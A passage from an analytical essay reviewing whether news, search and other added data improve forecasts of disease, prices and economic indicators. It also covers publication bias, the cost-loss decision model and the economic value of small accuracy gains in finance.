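| Paredes Amorin and colleagues | Aluminium price, 1 month | Metal and energy prices, exchange rates, inflation | Tone of Reuters headlines | 2007–2024 | RMSE −4.1%, MAE −4.4% |

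None of the five studies reports a significance test for these gains in its main text, so chance could explain the smaller ones. The volatility row uses the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), which gives calm days more weight than the MAE does, so it is only roughly comparable with the other rows. Most of the gains are well below the 15 to 19 per cent that Ortiz and colleagues emphasise for sovereign risk.

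### Disease surveillance

Doctors in Rio diagnose chikungunya long before the cases reach the official database. On average, the database contains only 26 per cent of a week's cases after one week and 74 per cent after four. The baseline model uses past delays to estimate how many cases are still missing. The augmented model also uses that week's Google searches about the disease, which are available immediately.

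Miller and colleagues compare their baseline model and their model with searches against a simple rule that repeats the count from three weeks earlier. The rule has an MAE of 187.9 cases, the baseline 124.8 and the model with searches 110.9. They report improvements of 34 and 41 per cent, both relative to the simple rule. Adding searches reduced the baseline's MAE by 11 per cent, which is more than the 7-point difference between those two percentages.

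The same distinction applies to early warning. In 2018, cases crossed the epidemic threshold of 104 a week in week 9. The simple rule would have detected this in week 15, the baseline model in week 12 and the model with searches in week 11. The baseline model therefore accounts for three of the four weeks of warning that the paper emphasises, and the searches account for one.

COVID-19 case counts seem an even more natural predictor, since people usually catch a disease before they go to hospital with it. Reich and colleagues tried 56 versions of a model for each set of inputs, chose the best of each using forecasts made from December 2020 to June 2021, and then tested the winners on the following year. They counted cases either by the date of the test or by the date of the report, and California had two sources for the second. The table shows the MAE gain over the best model that used only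 past admissions:

| Cases added | California, selection period | California, test period | Massachusetts, selection period | Massachusetts, test period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By test date | 21.7% | −5.2% | 7.7% | −2.7% |
| By report date, Johns Hopkins data | 15.2% | 1.7% | 4.5% | 7.6% |
| By report date, state data | 15.6% | −4.5% | | |

The forecasts in the selection period were also for dates after the data used to fit the models, so many analysts would have called them out-of-sample and published a gain of 22 per cent.

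A few very bad weeks did much of the damage. Over 15 weeks in the winter of 2021–22, the Massachusetts model with test-date cases was more accurate than its rivals in all but two. One of those two forecasts, made on 3 January near the peak of the Omicron wave, predicted 1,559 admissions a day by the end of the month. The model without cases predicted 441, and the actual number was 198. (Reich and colleagues add that their conclusions also hold for median errors, so the bad weeks may not be the whole explanation.)

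The link between cases and admissions was also unstable. Home tests kept many infections out of the official counts, and hospitals discovered some cases only when they tested patients on arrival. Late data cannot explain the poor result, because every model used the final, corrected figures. In real time, forecasts using the test-date counts would probably have been even worse.

The flu study has the largest gain in the first table, but its added data contained no news about the current season. US hospitals began reporting flu admissions to the present system in 2020, and by autumn 2023 it had recorded only one normal season. Ray and colleagues therefore also trained their model on past seasons from two older systems, one for hospital admissions and one for doctor visits. This lowered the MAE from 63.7 to 46.3. The extra data gave the model more examples of how a flu season unfolds, whereas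 a news indicator adds a coefficient to estimate from the same few examples.

The baseline was weak as well. Its MAE of 63.7 was only 6 per cent below that of a persistence forecast, and a simpler autoregressive model using the same admissions data had an MAE of 60.0. The gain over that simpler model is 23 per cent, which is still large but comes from a single season.

### Volatility and aluminium prices

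Kong and colleagues took more care than most to avoid look-ahead bias, converting each day's articles into numbers with a language model whose training text ended a year earlier. Adding news lowered the MAPE for all seven stocks, by 5.0 per cent on average. The gain was 9.3 per cent for the oil company ConocoPhillips and 0.5 per cent for the drug maker Gilead.

For three of the seven companies, however, a plain regression on past volatility had a lower MAPE than their neural network without text. Measured against the better of these two for each stock, the average gain falls to 4.5 per cent. They also chose the seven companies for the amount of news about them, so the result may not carry over to companies that newspapers seldom mention.

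Lis and colleagues, by contrast, found that news rarely helped forecast volatility. But they used market-wide news and a much slower-moving target, so both results could easily be right.

The aluminium study tested five types of neural network, four lengths of price history and three news sources. In the pair of models that Paredes Amorin and colleagues highlight, adding the tone of Reuters headlines raised the RMSE from 120.17 to 125.12 dollars a tonne. For another of the networks, a bidirectional LSTM (a network designed for sequences), adding a news source lowered the RMSE in three of twelve comparisons and the MAE in four. The changes in RMSE ranged from a 4.4 per cent increase to a 2.8 per cent reduction. Sentiment did clearly help one of the five networks.

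The paper's abstract doesn't mention these errors. It reports a better return for the risk taken in volatile months. In a simulation, the highlighted model with news earned 292 per cent, the highest return among 60 set-ups that used news. The highest among the 20 set-ups without news was 131 per cent. Because the group with news had three times as many set-ups, its highest return would usually be larger even if the news were worthless.

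### Growth, jobs and inflation

Economists have tested newspaper text on the main economic statistics for years, though often with p-values or charts as their main results instead of percentage gains. The closest match to a with-and-without test is by Barbaglia, Consoli and Manzan (2022), in *Forecasting with Economic News*. They measured the tone of 6.6 million articles from six US newspapers on six topics, such as unemployment and monetary policy. The baseline used the target's own past and three indexes that summarise a wide range of economic and financial data. They forecast from 2002 to 2019 using vintage data, and tested all horizons jointly for lower squared errors than the baseline's. These are the p-values:

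| Target | Average of the six news forecasts | Best single topic | Model that selects its own predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 0.143 | 0.646 | 0.675 |
| Industrial production | 0.006 | 0.035 | 0.987 |
| Employment | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.051 |
| Consumer prices | 0.020 | 0.030 | 0.987 |

The first column is the most convincing, because nobody had to choose a topic after seeing the results. The second column is weaker evidence than it looks, because even if news were useless, the best of six independent topics would have a p-value of 0.035 or lower about 19 per cent of the time. For GDP, 18 years provide only 72 quarters, so a p-value of 0.143 is weak evidence either way.

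Two of the baseline's three indexes did not yet exist in 2002, so forecasters at the time could not have used them. This advantage probably made it harder for the news to improve the forecast.

Ellingsen, Larsen and Thorsrud (2020), in *News media vs. FRED-MD for macroeconomic forecasting*, mostly tested forecasts from news against forecasts from FRED-MD, a standard collection of more than 100 monthly US indicators. They sorted 22.5 million Dow Jones articles into 80 topics and based the news forecasts on those topics. Over 1996–2020, the news forecasts were better for consumption in seven of nine comparisons, and most of those differences were significant at the 10 per cent level. They were worse for investment in all nine. For GDP, neither source was significantly better.

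These comparisons are between the best of three news models and the best of three models using economic data, and the news results varied more across methods. The best of three equally good methods will look about 0.85 standard deviations better than their average by luck alone, so comparing only the best models favours the more variable source. Ellingsen and colleagues dealt with this by also combining the forecasts, using weights estimated only from earlier data. News received more than 70 per cent of the weight for consumption during most of the period, and more than half for GDP, which is good evidence that news contained information the economic indicators lacked. But the main models left out the target's own past values, which usually improve accuracy, so a forecaster who included them might have gained less from news.

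Kalamara, Turrell and colleagues (2022), in *Making text count*, also found that text from three UK newspapers improved forecasts of GDP, inflation and unemployment, even when the forecasts already used other relevant data. In their summary, *Machine learning the news for better macroeconomic forecasting* (2020), Turrell, Kalamara and colleagues report that the news helped only when they used supervised machine learning, which uses past outcomes to learn which words matter.

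The most useful kind of news also seems to depend on the country. In *Forecasting GDP in Europe with Textual Data* (2024), news about unemployment and inflation was the most useful for Germany, while news about monetary policy was particularly relevant for Spain and Italy.

### What goes with larger gains

The best-supported pattern is that gains are larger over weak baselines. It appears within single studies, where the added source is the same and only the baseline changes. In Preis and Moat's study, for instance, flu searches brought by far the largest gain when the baseline had only four weeks of training data. In the chikungunya, flu and volatility studies, the gain also shrinks when the baseline is a better model.

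Extra information also improves a forecast more when official data are delayed, because it fills the gap until those data arrive. The error of one of Ellingsen and colleagues' consumption models based on economic data fell by roughly 20 per cent between the first and third months of a quarter as figures arrived. Their news models hardly improved, so their relative advantage was greatest at the start of the quarter. The chikungunya result and Kandula and Shaman's work on flu fit this pattern. However, comparisons between diseases or countries are weak evidence, because they differ in much more than the delay.

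The evidence is mixed on whether extra information helps most at short horizons, as forecasters often expect. Adding case counts worsened admissions forecasts most at horizons beyond three weeks. In consumption forecasts, however, news did best against economic indicators one quarter ahead, not in the current quarter. In Barbaglia and colleagues' full-sample tests, news predicted GDP mainly at long horizons and consumer prices mainly at short ones.

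Gains may more typically rise and then fall as the horizon lengthens. At very short horizons the latest value already predicts the target well, and at very long ones no source helps much. Kandula and Shaman's gains from flu searches follow this pattern, peaking at two weeks, but their study covers only one disease in one country.

The evidence that extra information helps forecasts most in turbulent times is limited, though the claim is popular and plausible. Turrell and colleagues report the largest improvements in periods of economic stress. News-based forecasts of US consumption and GDP improved relative to the alternatives around the 2008–09 recession, but forecasts of investment did nearly the opposite. Barbaglia and colleagues found that the benefits came in episodes. Since the US had only two recessions between 1996 and 2019, no test on those years can establish a general rule.

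Epidemics show why "turbulent" may be the wrong category. Google searches reduced the chikungunya error by 11.8 per cent in epidemic weeks, hardly more than the 11.1 per cent overall. The timing within an epidemic mattered more:

| Epidemic | Error reduction before the peak | Error reduction after the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 16% | 7% |
| 2019 | 15% | −4% |

McDonald and colleagues found almost the reverse for COVID-19, with gains concentrated when cases were flat or falling. The hospital study's forecasts were worst at the peak, when the extra data made the model extrapolate a rise that was about to end.

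### Why published gains are probably too high

According to the literature review in *Macroeconomic forecasting through news, emotions and narrative* (2020), most publications favour using media sentiment in economic forecasts. Sentiment may usually help, but studies that find no gain may also be published less often, because researchers tend to move on to another project or journal editors are less interested in the results.

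Publishing only statistically significant gains can inflate the average published gain. Suppose a source truly lowers the RMSE by 3 per cent, and each study estimates this with a standard error of 3 percentage points. If only gains significant at the 5 per cent level are published, a study must find a gain of at least 5.9 per cent. About one in six will, and their average gain will be 7.5 per cent, two and a half times the true gain. Longer tests reduce this inflation by lowering the standard error. With a standard error of 1 percentage point, 85 per cent of studies would be published, and their average gain would be 3.3 per cent.

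Nobody knows how strict the publication filter is, because we can't see the unpublished tests. But selection within a study also inflates reported gains, and the effect may have been large in the hospital study. California's gain of 22 per cent became a loss of 5 per cent on new data, although the pandemic also changed between the two periods. Choosing stocks with plenty of news, or the most profitable of 60 set-ups, inflates results too.

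Null results therefore deserve more attention than they usually get, but also the same scrutiny as gains. The hospital study shows that a source can fail to improve a forecast even when there is an obvious causal reason to expect it to help and it correlates highly with the target (above 0.8 at the best lag). The study can't show that case counts never help, because it covers two states and about a year, dominated by one very large wave.

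An analyst deciding whether to buy a source can allow for all this by averaging the published gain with what similar sources have achieved, weighting each by the inverse of its squared uncertainty. Suppose similar sources have true gains of 2 per cent on average, with a standard deviation of 3 points, and a new study reports 10 per cent with a standard error of 4. The estimate is then

(2/3² + 10/4²) / (1/3² + 1/4²) = 4.9 per cent

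about half the published figure. It should be lower still if the study reported only its best model.

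## Does a smaller error make a forecast more useful?

A smaller error makes a forecast more useful only if it leads someone to a better decision, which even a large improvement may not do. A tiny improvement may still change many decisions.

### Forecasts near a threshold

Suppose a road authority spreads grit whenever the forecast minimum temperature is 0°C or below. Gritting costs $10,000 a night, and ice on ungritted roads costs $80,000 in accidents and delays. The authority tests whether data from roadside sensors improve its forecasts. To keep the arithmetic simple, every night within a week is the same:

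| | Mild week | Freezing week |
|---|---|---|
| Actual minimum | 6.00°C | −1.98°C |
| Forecast without sensors | 8.00°C | 0.02°C |
| Forecast with sensors | 7.80°C | −0.02°C |
| Fall in MAE | 10% | 2% |
| Nights on which the decision changes | 0 | 7 |
| Saving | $0 | $490,000 |

In the mild week, both forecasts are far above freezing, so the authority doesn't treat the roads whichever one it uses. In the freezing week, a change of 0.04 degrees moves every forecast across the threshold and saves the authority $70,000 a night.

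Real cases are rarely this stark, but an analyst can easily check them by counting the dates on which the two forecasts fall on opposite sides of the threshold and seeing which forecast was right on each date. On all other dates, the difference in error does not help this user.

### The cost-loss model

Waiting for a forecast of 0°C is a poor rule for this authority anyway, because a night of untreated ice costs eight times as much as gritting. Meteorologists have a simple model for finding a better rule, which Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traces to the early twentieth century. A user can pay a cost C for protection, or go without and suffer a loss L if the bad weather comes. If its probability is p, going without protection costs p × L on average. The user should therefore protect when

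p > C/L

The authority's cost-loss ratio is 10/80, or one in eight, so it should grit whenever the chance of ice is higher than that, even if the most likely temperature is above freezing.

The model also puts a value on a set of forecasts:

value = (E₀ − E₁) / (E₀ − E*)

E₁ is the user's average expense with the forecasts, and E* is the expense with perfect ones. E₀ is the expense of always protecting or never protecting, whichever is lower. The value is 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for forecasts that save nothing.

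Suppose ice forms on 20 nights out of 100. Without sensors, the forecasts warn of 15 of them and give 10 false alarms. With sensors, they warn of 17 and give 14 false alarms. The table compares the authority with a builder who would also lose $80,000 on an unprotected icy night but has to pay $48,000 for protection, a ratio of 0.6:

| Expense over 100 nights | Road authority | Builder |
|---|---|---|
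| Better fixed policy | $1,000,000 (always protect) | $1,600,000 (never protect) |
| Warnings without sensors | $650,000 | $1,600,000 |
| Warnings with sensors | $550,000 | $1,728,000 |
| Perfect warnings | $200,000 | $960,000 |

The sensors raise the number of wrong forecasts from 15 to 17, but they save the authority $100,000 and raise the value of its warnings from 0.44 to 0.56. A builder who followed the new warnings would lose $128,000 and would do better to ignore them.

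The value of real weather forecasts also varies between users. Richardson examined predictions by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts of whether more than a millimetre of rain would fall five days later. A single yes-or-no forecast gave users with a cost-loss ratio near 0.3 about 40 per cent of the value of a perfect forecast, but had no value for users with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6. Probability forecasts were useful to a much wider range of users because each could choose the probability at which to act.

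The users who get no value from the single forecast may be typical. Richardson cites studies that estimate cost/loss ratios of 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard owners, 0.03 for raisin growers and 0.125 for gritting roads.

The cost-loss model assumes that protection is completely effective and that each decision is independent of the others. *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* adds losses that build on each other and users who stop trusting warnings after repeated false alarms, and finds that the value of forecasts depends heavily on such assumptions. Still, even a rough cost-loss calculation is a better guide to a forecast's value for a particular user than a percentage gain in MAE. *Economic and Statistical Measures of Forecast Accuracy* criticizes standard textbooks on economic forecasting for hardly mentioning this way of evaluating forecasts.

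### Why tiny gains can matter in finance

An investor decides how much to hold rather than whether to act, so even a slight change in the forecast changes the decision. In *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, Campbell and Thompson (2008) calculated what a small improvement in stock market forecasts is worth.

Their calculation uses the Sharpe ratio, which is an investment's average return above the riskless interest rate divided by the standard deviation of that return. Let S be the market's Sharpe ratio and R² the out-of-sample R² of the forecasts, measured against the historical average return. The investor wants a high return but dislikes variance, to a degree γ. The investor's average return above the riskless rate is then

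without the forecasts: S² / γ

with the forecasts: (S² + R²) / [γ(1 − R²)]

When R² and S² are small, the forecasts raise the average return by a proportion of about R²/S². S² is small over a month, so an R² that looks negligible can still be large compared with it.

In Campbell and Thompson's data from 1871 to 2005, the market's monthly Sharpe ratio was 0.108, so S² was about 1.2 per cent. A forecast based on the ratio of smoothed company earnings to share prices had a monthly R² of 0.43 per cent. Using that forecast raises the average return by 0.43/1.2, or 36 per cent. For an investor with a γ of 3, that is an extra 1.7 percentage points a year.

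An R² of 0.5 per cent corresponds to an RMSE gain of only 0.25 per cent, but by the same formula it raises the average return by 42 per cent, or about 2 percentage points a year when γ is 3. *Forecasting Stock Market Returns* (Ferreira and Santa-Clara, 2008) reports a monthly R² of nearly 1.6 per cent, an RMSE gain of 0.8 per cent. An investor who used its forecasts would have had a Sharpe ratio 77 per cent higher than one who used the historical average.

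The formula can also help identify implausibly good results. A 10 per cent RMSE gain would be unremarkable for many targets, but for monthly stock returns it implies an R² of 19 per cent and an average return about 21 times as high. Campbell and Thompson call regressions with a large R² "too profitable to believe". An analyst who finds one should first check for leaked data.

### Subtracting risk and trading costs

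Part of the extra return compensates the investor for extra risk, because they hold more stocks when the forecast is high. With an R² of 0.5 per cent, the average return rises by 42 per cent and the standard deviation of returns by about 19 per cent. The investor's Sharpe ratio therefore rises by about 19 per cent, from 0.37 to 0.45 a year. In this model the added risk offsets half of the added return, leaving a benefit of about 1 per cent a year.

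Campbell and Thompson interpret this benefit as the highest annual fee the investor would pay for the forecasts. They also calculated it under more realistic limits, which ruled out short selling and capped stocks at 150 per cent of the portfolio. Benefits of half a percentage point a year were common, before trading costs.

Those costs depend on how quickly the signal changes. Suppose the monthly standard deviation of stock returns is 5 per cent and each month's signal is unrelated to the last. An investor with a γ of 3 would then trade about half the value of the portfolio every month. If trading costs 0.1 per cent of the amount traded, the investor would pay 0.6 per cent a year, leaving a benefit of 0.4 per cent. Signals such as the earnings ratio change slowly, so they require far less trading.

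The calculation also assumes that the investor knows the forecasts work. A predictor with a true R² of 0.5 per cent has only about an even chance of being significant at the 5 per cent level in 64 years of monthly data. Small gains in finance can be valuable, but an investor may have to act on them long before there is good evidence that they are real.

### When profit and accuracy part ways

In actual trading, a forecast with a lower squared error often doesn't earn a better return, although it always does in Campbell and Thompson's formula. Leitch and Tanner (1991), in *Economic Forecast Evaluation*, asked why firms pay for professional forecasts that have about the same RMSE or MAE as a naive model. They found that these error measures were only very weakly related to the profits from using the forecasts.

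*Economic Criteria for Evaluating Commodity Price Forecasts* (Dorfman and McIntosh, 1997) reports that in Leitch and Tanner's results for forecasts of US Treasury bill rates, a higher RMSE often went with higher profits, though not significantly. Profits were significantly related to how often a forecast got the direction right.

A forecast with a smaller error can be less useful to a trader who simply buys or sells, because that trader needs only the direction. Suppose a price is 100 today. If the forecast is 101 and the price goes to 110, the error is 9, but the trader buys and makes 10. If the forecast is 99 and the price goes to 101, the error is only 2, but the trader sells and loses 1.

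Dorfman and McIntosh compared two ways of choosing a forecast, using hog prices from 1977 to 1992. Each quarter they followed one of three forecasts, from an economic model, a time series model and a group of experts. They earned an average of $341 a quarter on one contract when they chose the forecast with the lowest MSE over the past year, and $669 when they chose by past profit. But the quarterly profits had a standard deviation of over $2,000, so each average has a standard error of about $260, and the difference could easily be luck.

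Cenesizoglu and Timmermann (2012), in *Do return prediction models add economic value?*, found it very common for a stock return model to have a higher MSE than a constant forecast and still improve portfolio decisions. Some of these forecasts may have moved in the right direction but too far, and an investor can still profit from such a forecast by scaling it down or limiting the size of each position. Forecast accuracy and economic value were still positively correlated in general, but *Lost in Translation* (2024) describes the relationship in this literature as often very fragile.

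### Two news signals and one portfolio

*The Information Content of News Embeddings* (He, 2026) shows how much a portfolio can improve while the squared error hardly changes. The study uses Dow Jones headlines about US companies to forecast each company's share return from the first market opening after the news to the next day's opening. The test period is 2004 to 2025.

The baseline signal sorts headlines into 873 categories, such as analyst downgrades, and forecasts the average return that followed each category over the previous eight years. The added signal uses embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent a text. A regression on the embeddings forecasts the part of the return that the category average leaves unexplained. He tried two language models, RoBERTa and Llama-2, and tested each signal with an imaginary portfolio that buys the tenth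 of stocks with the highest forecasts every day and bets against the lowest tenth:

| Signal | Out-of-sample R² | Sharpe ratio, equal weights | Sharpe ratio, weights by company value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories only | 0.0875% | 6.35 | 2.30 |
| Categories + RoBERTa | 0.0904% | 6.92 | 2.47 |
| Categories + Llama-2 | 0.0793% | 6.83 | 2.45 |

RoBERTa's embeddings lowered the RMSE by about 0.0015 per cent, and Llama-2's raised it slightly. Neither change in squared error was significant. However, both sets of embeddings raised the equal-weighted Sharpe ratio, and those increases were significant.

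The portfolio depends only on which stocks have the highest and lowest forecasts, so a forecast can rank stocks better while exaggerating the differences between their returns. There is some evidence that the forecasts from embeddings alone do exaggerate. When they differed by 1 percentage point between two stocks, the actual returns differed by only about 0.7 points on average.

The increases were smaller, and not significant, when He weighted stocks by company value. Equal weighting puts as much money into a small company as into a large one, and the news signals worked best for small companies, whose shares also cost more to trade. He assumes a trading cost of 0.1 per cent for each full turnover of the portfolio, or 0.2 per cent for the smallest companies. These costs reduce the Sharpe ratio of the category signal from 6.35 to 2.50 with equal weighting, and from 2.30 to −0.72 with weighting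 by company value.

The net ratios improve to 2.79 and −0.07 if the investor trades more slowly, closing only half the gap to the ideal portfolio each day. But He gives net ratios only for single signals, not for the combinations, so it is unclear how much of the improvement from adding embeddings would remain after trading costs.

### What the source itself costs

The saving from better decisions also has to cover the cost of the source. For one year,

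net value = saving from better decisions − price of the data − upkeep − expected cost of losing the source

The roadside sensors save the authority $100,000 in a 100-night winter. Suppose the data cost $40,000 a year and staff spend $25,000 repairing sensors and checking for faults. Suppose also that the supplier has a 10 per cent chance of closing each year and that replacing the system would cost $50,000, which adds an expected cost of $5,000 a year. The net value is $30,000 a year. If the true saving were 60 per cent of the measured one, the authority would lose $10,000 a year.

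The risk of losing a data source is easy to overlook in a historical test, where the data are always available. When Google Flu Trends ended, any health department that relied on it lost that input. Keeping the baseline model running is a sensible precaution, because an augmented model with a missing input may do worse than a model that never used it.

The price of data is often fixed, so whether it is worth buying also depends on how much the user invests. An investor who gains an extra 0.4 per cent a year from the data, after trading costs, needs a portfolio of $12.5 million to cover a $50,000 subscription. A very large investor can spread the subscription over more money, but large trades move market prices and reduce the percentage gain.

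### The case for MAE and RMSE

Researchers who publish a forecast usually don't know who will use it, but they can calculate MAE and RMSE without knowing. If users act when the temperature is above some threshold, a forecast of 3 degrees with an outcome of 8 misleads only those whose thresholds lie between 3 and 8. The absolute error is therefore the width of the range of thresholds at which the forecast leads to the wrong action, and the MAE is the average of that width over all forecasts.

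Richardson's *Evaluation of ensemble forecasts* describes the equivalent result for probability forecasts. Averaging their value over users with every cost-loss ratio from 0 to 1 gives a skill score based on the Brier score. Averaging again over all thresholds gives a skill score based on the continuous ranked probability score, which equals the absolute error for a single-number forecast. A general accuracy measure is therefore an average of usefulness over a very broad set of users.

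Real users' cost-loss ratios are not spread evenly, which weakens this defence. The European forecasts of heavy rain five days ahead had a Brier skill score of only 0.06, but the users who benefited most got about 60 per cent of the value of perfect information. Those users had very low cost-loss ratios, as many real users seem to.

The better argument for MAE and RMSE is that researchers can't improve them as easily by choosing a favourable trading strategy. In He's study, the same category forecasts had net Sharpe ratios from −0.72 to 2.79, depending only on how the portfolio weighted stocks and how fast it traded. He reports the whole range, but a less careful researcher could publish only the best figure. Dorfman and McIntosh favour economic measures but concede that studies using them are harder to compare than studies using MSE, because the results depend on trading rules.

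An analyst working for a known user can get most of the benefits of both approaches by writing down the decision rule, the costs and the trading assumptions before the test, then reporting the net saving alongside the MAE or RMSE. For the road authority, that would mean setting the one-in-eight threshold in the autumn and calculating the net saving in the spring.
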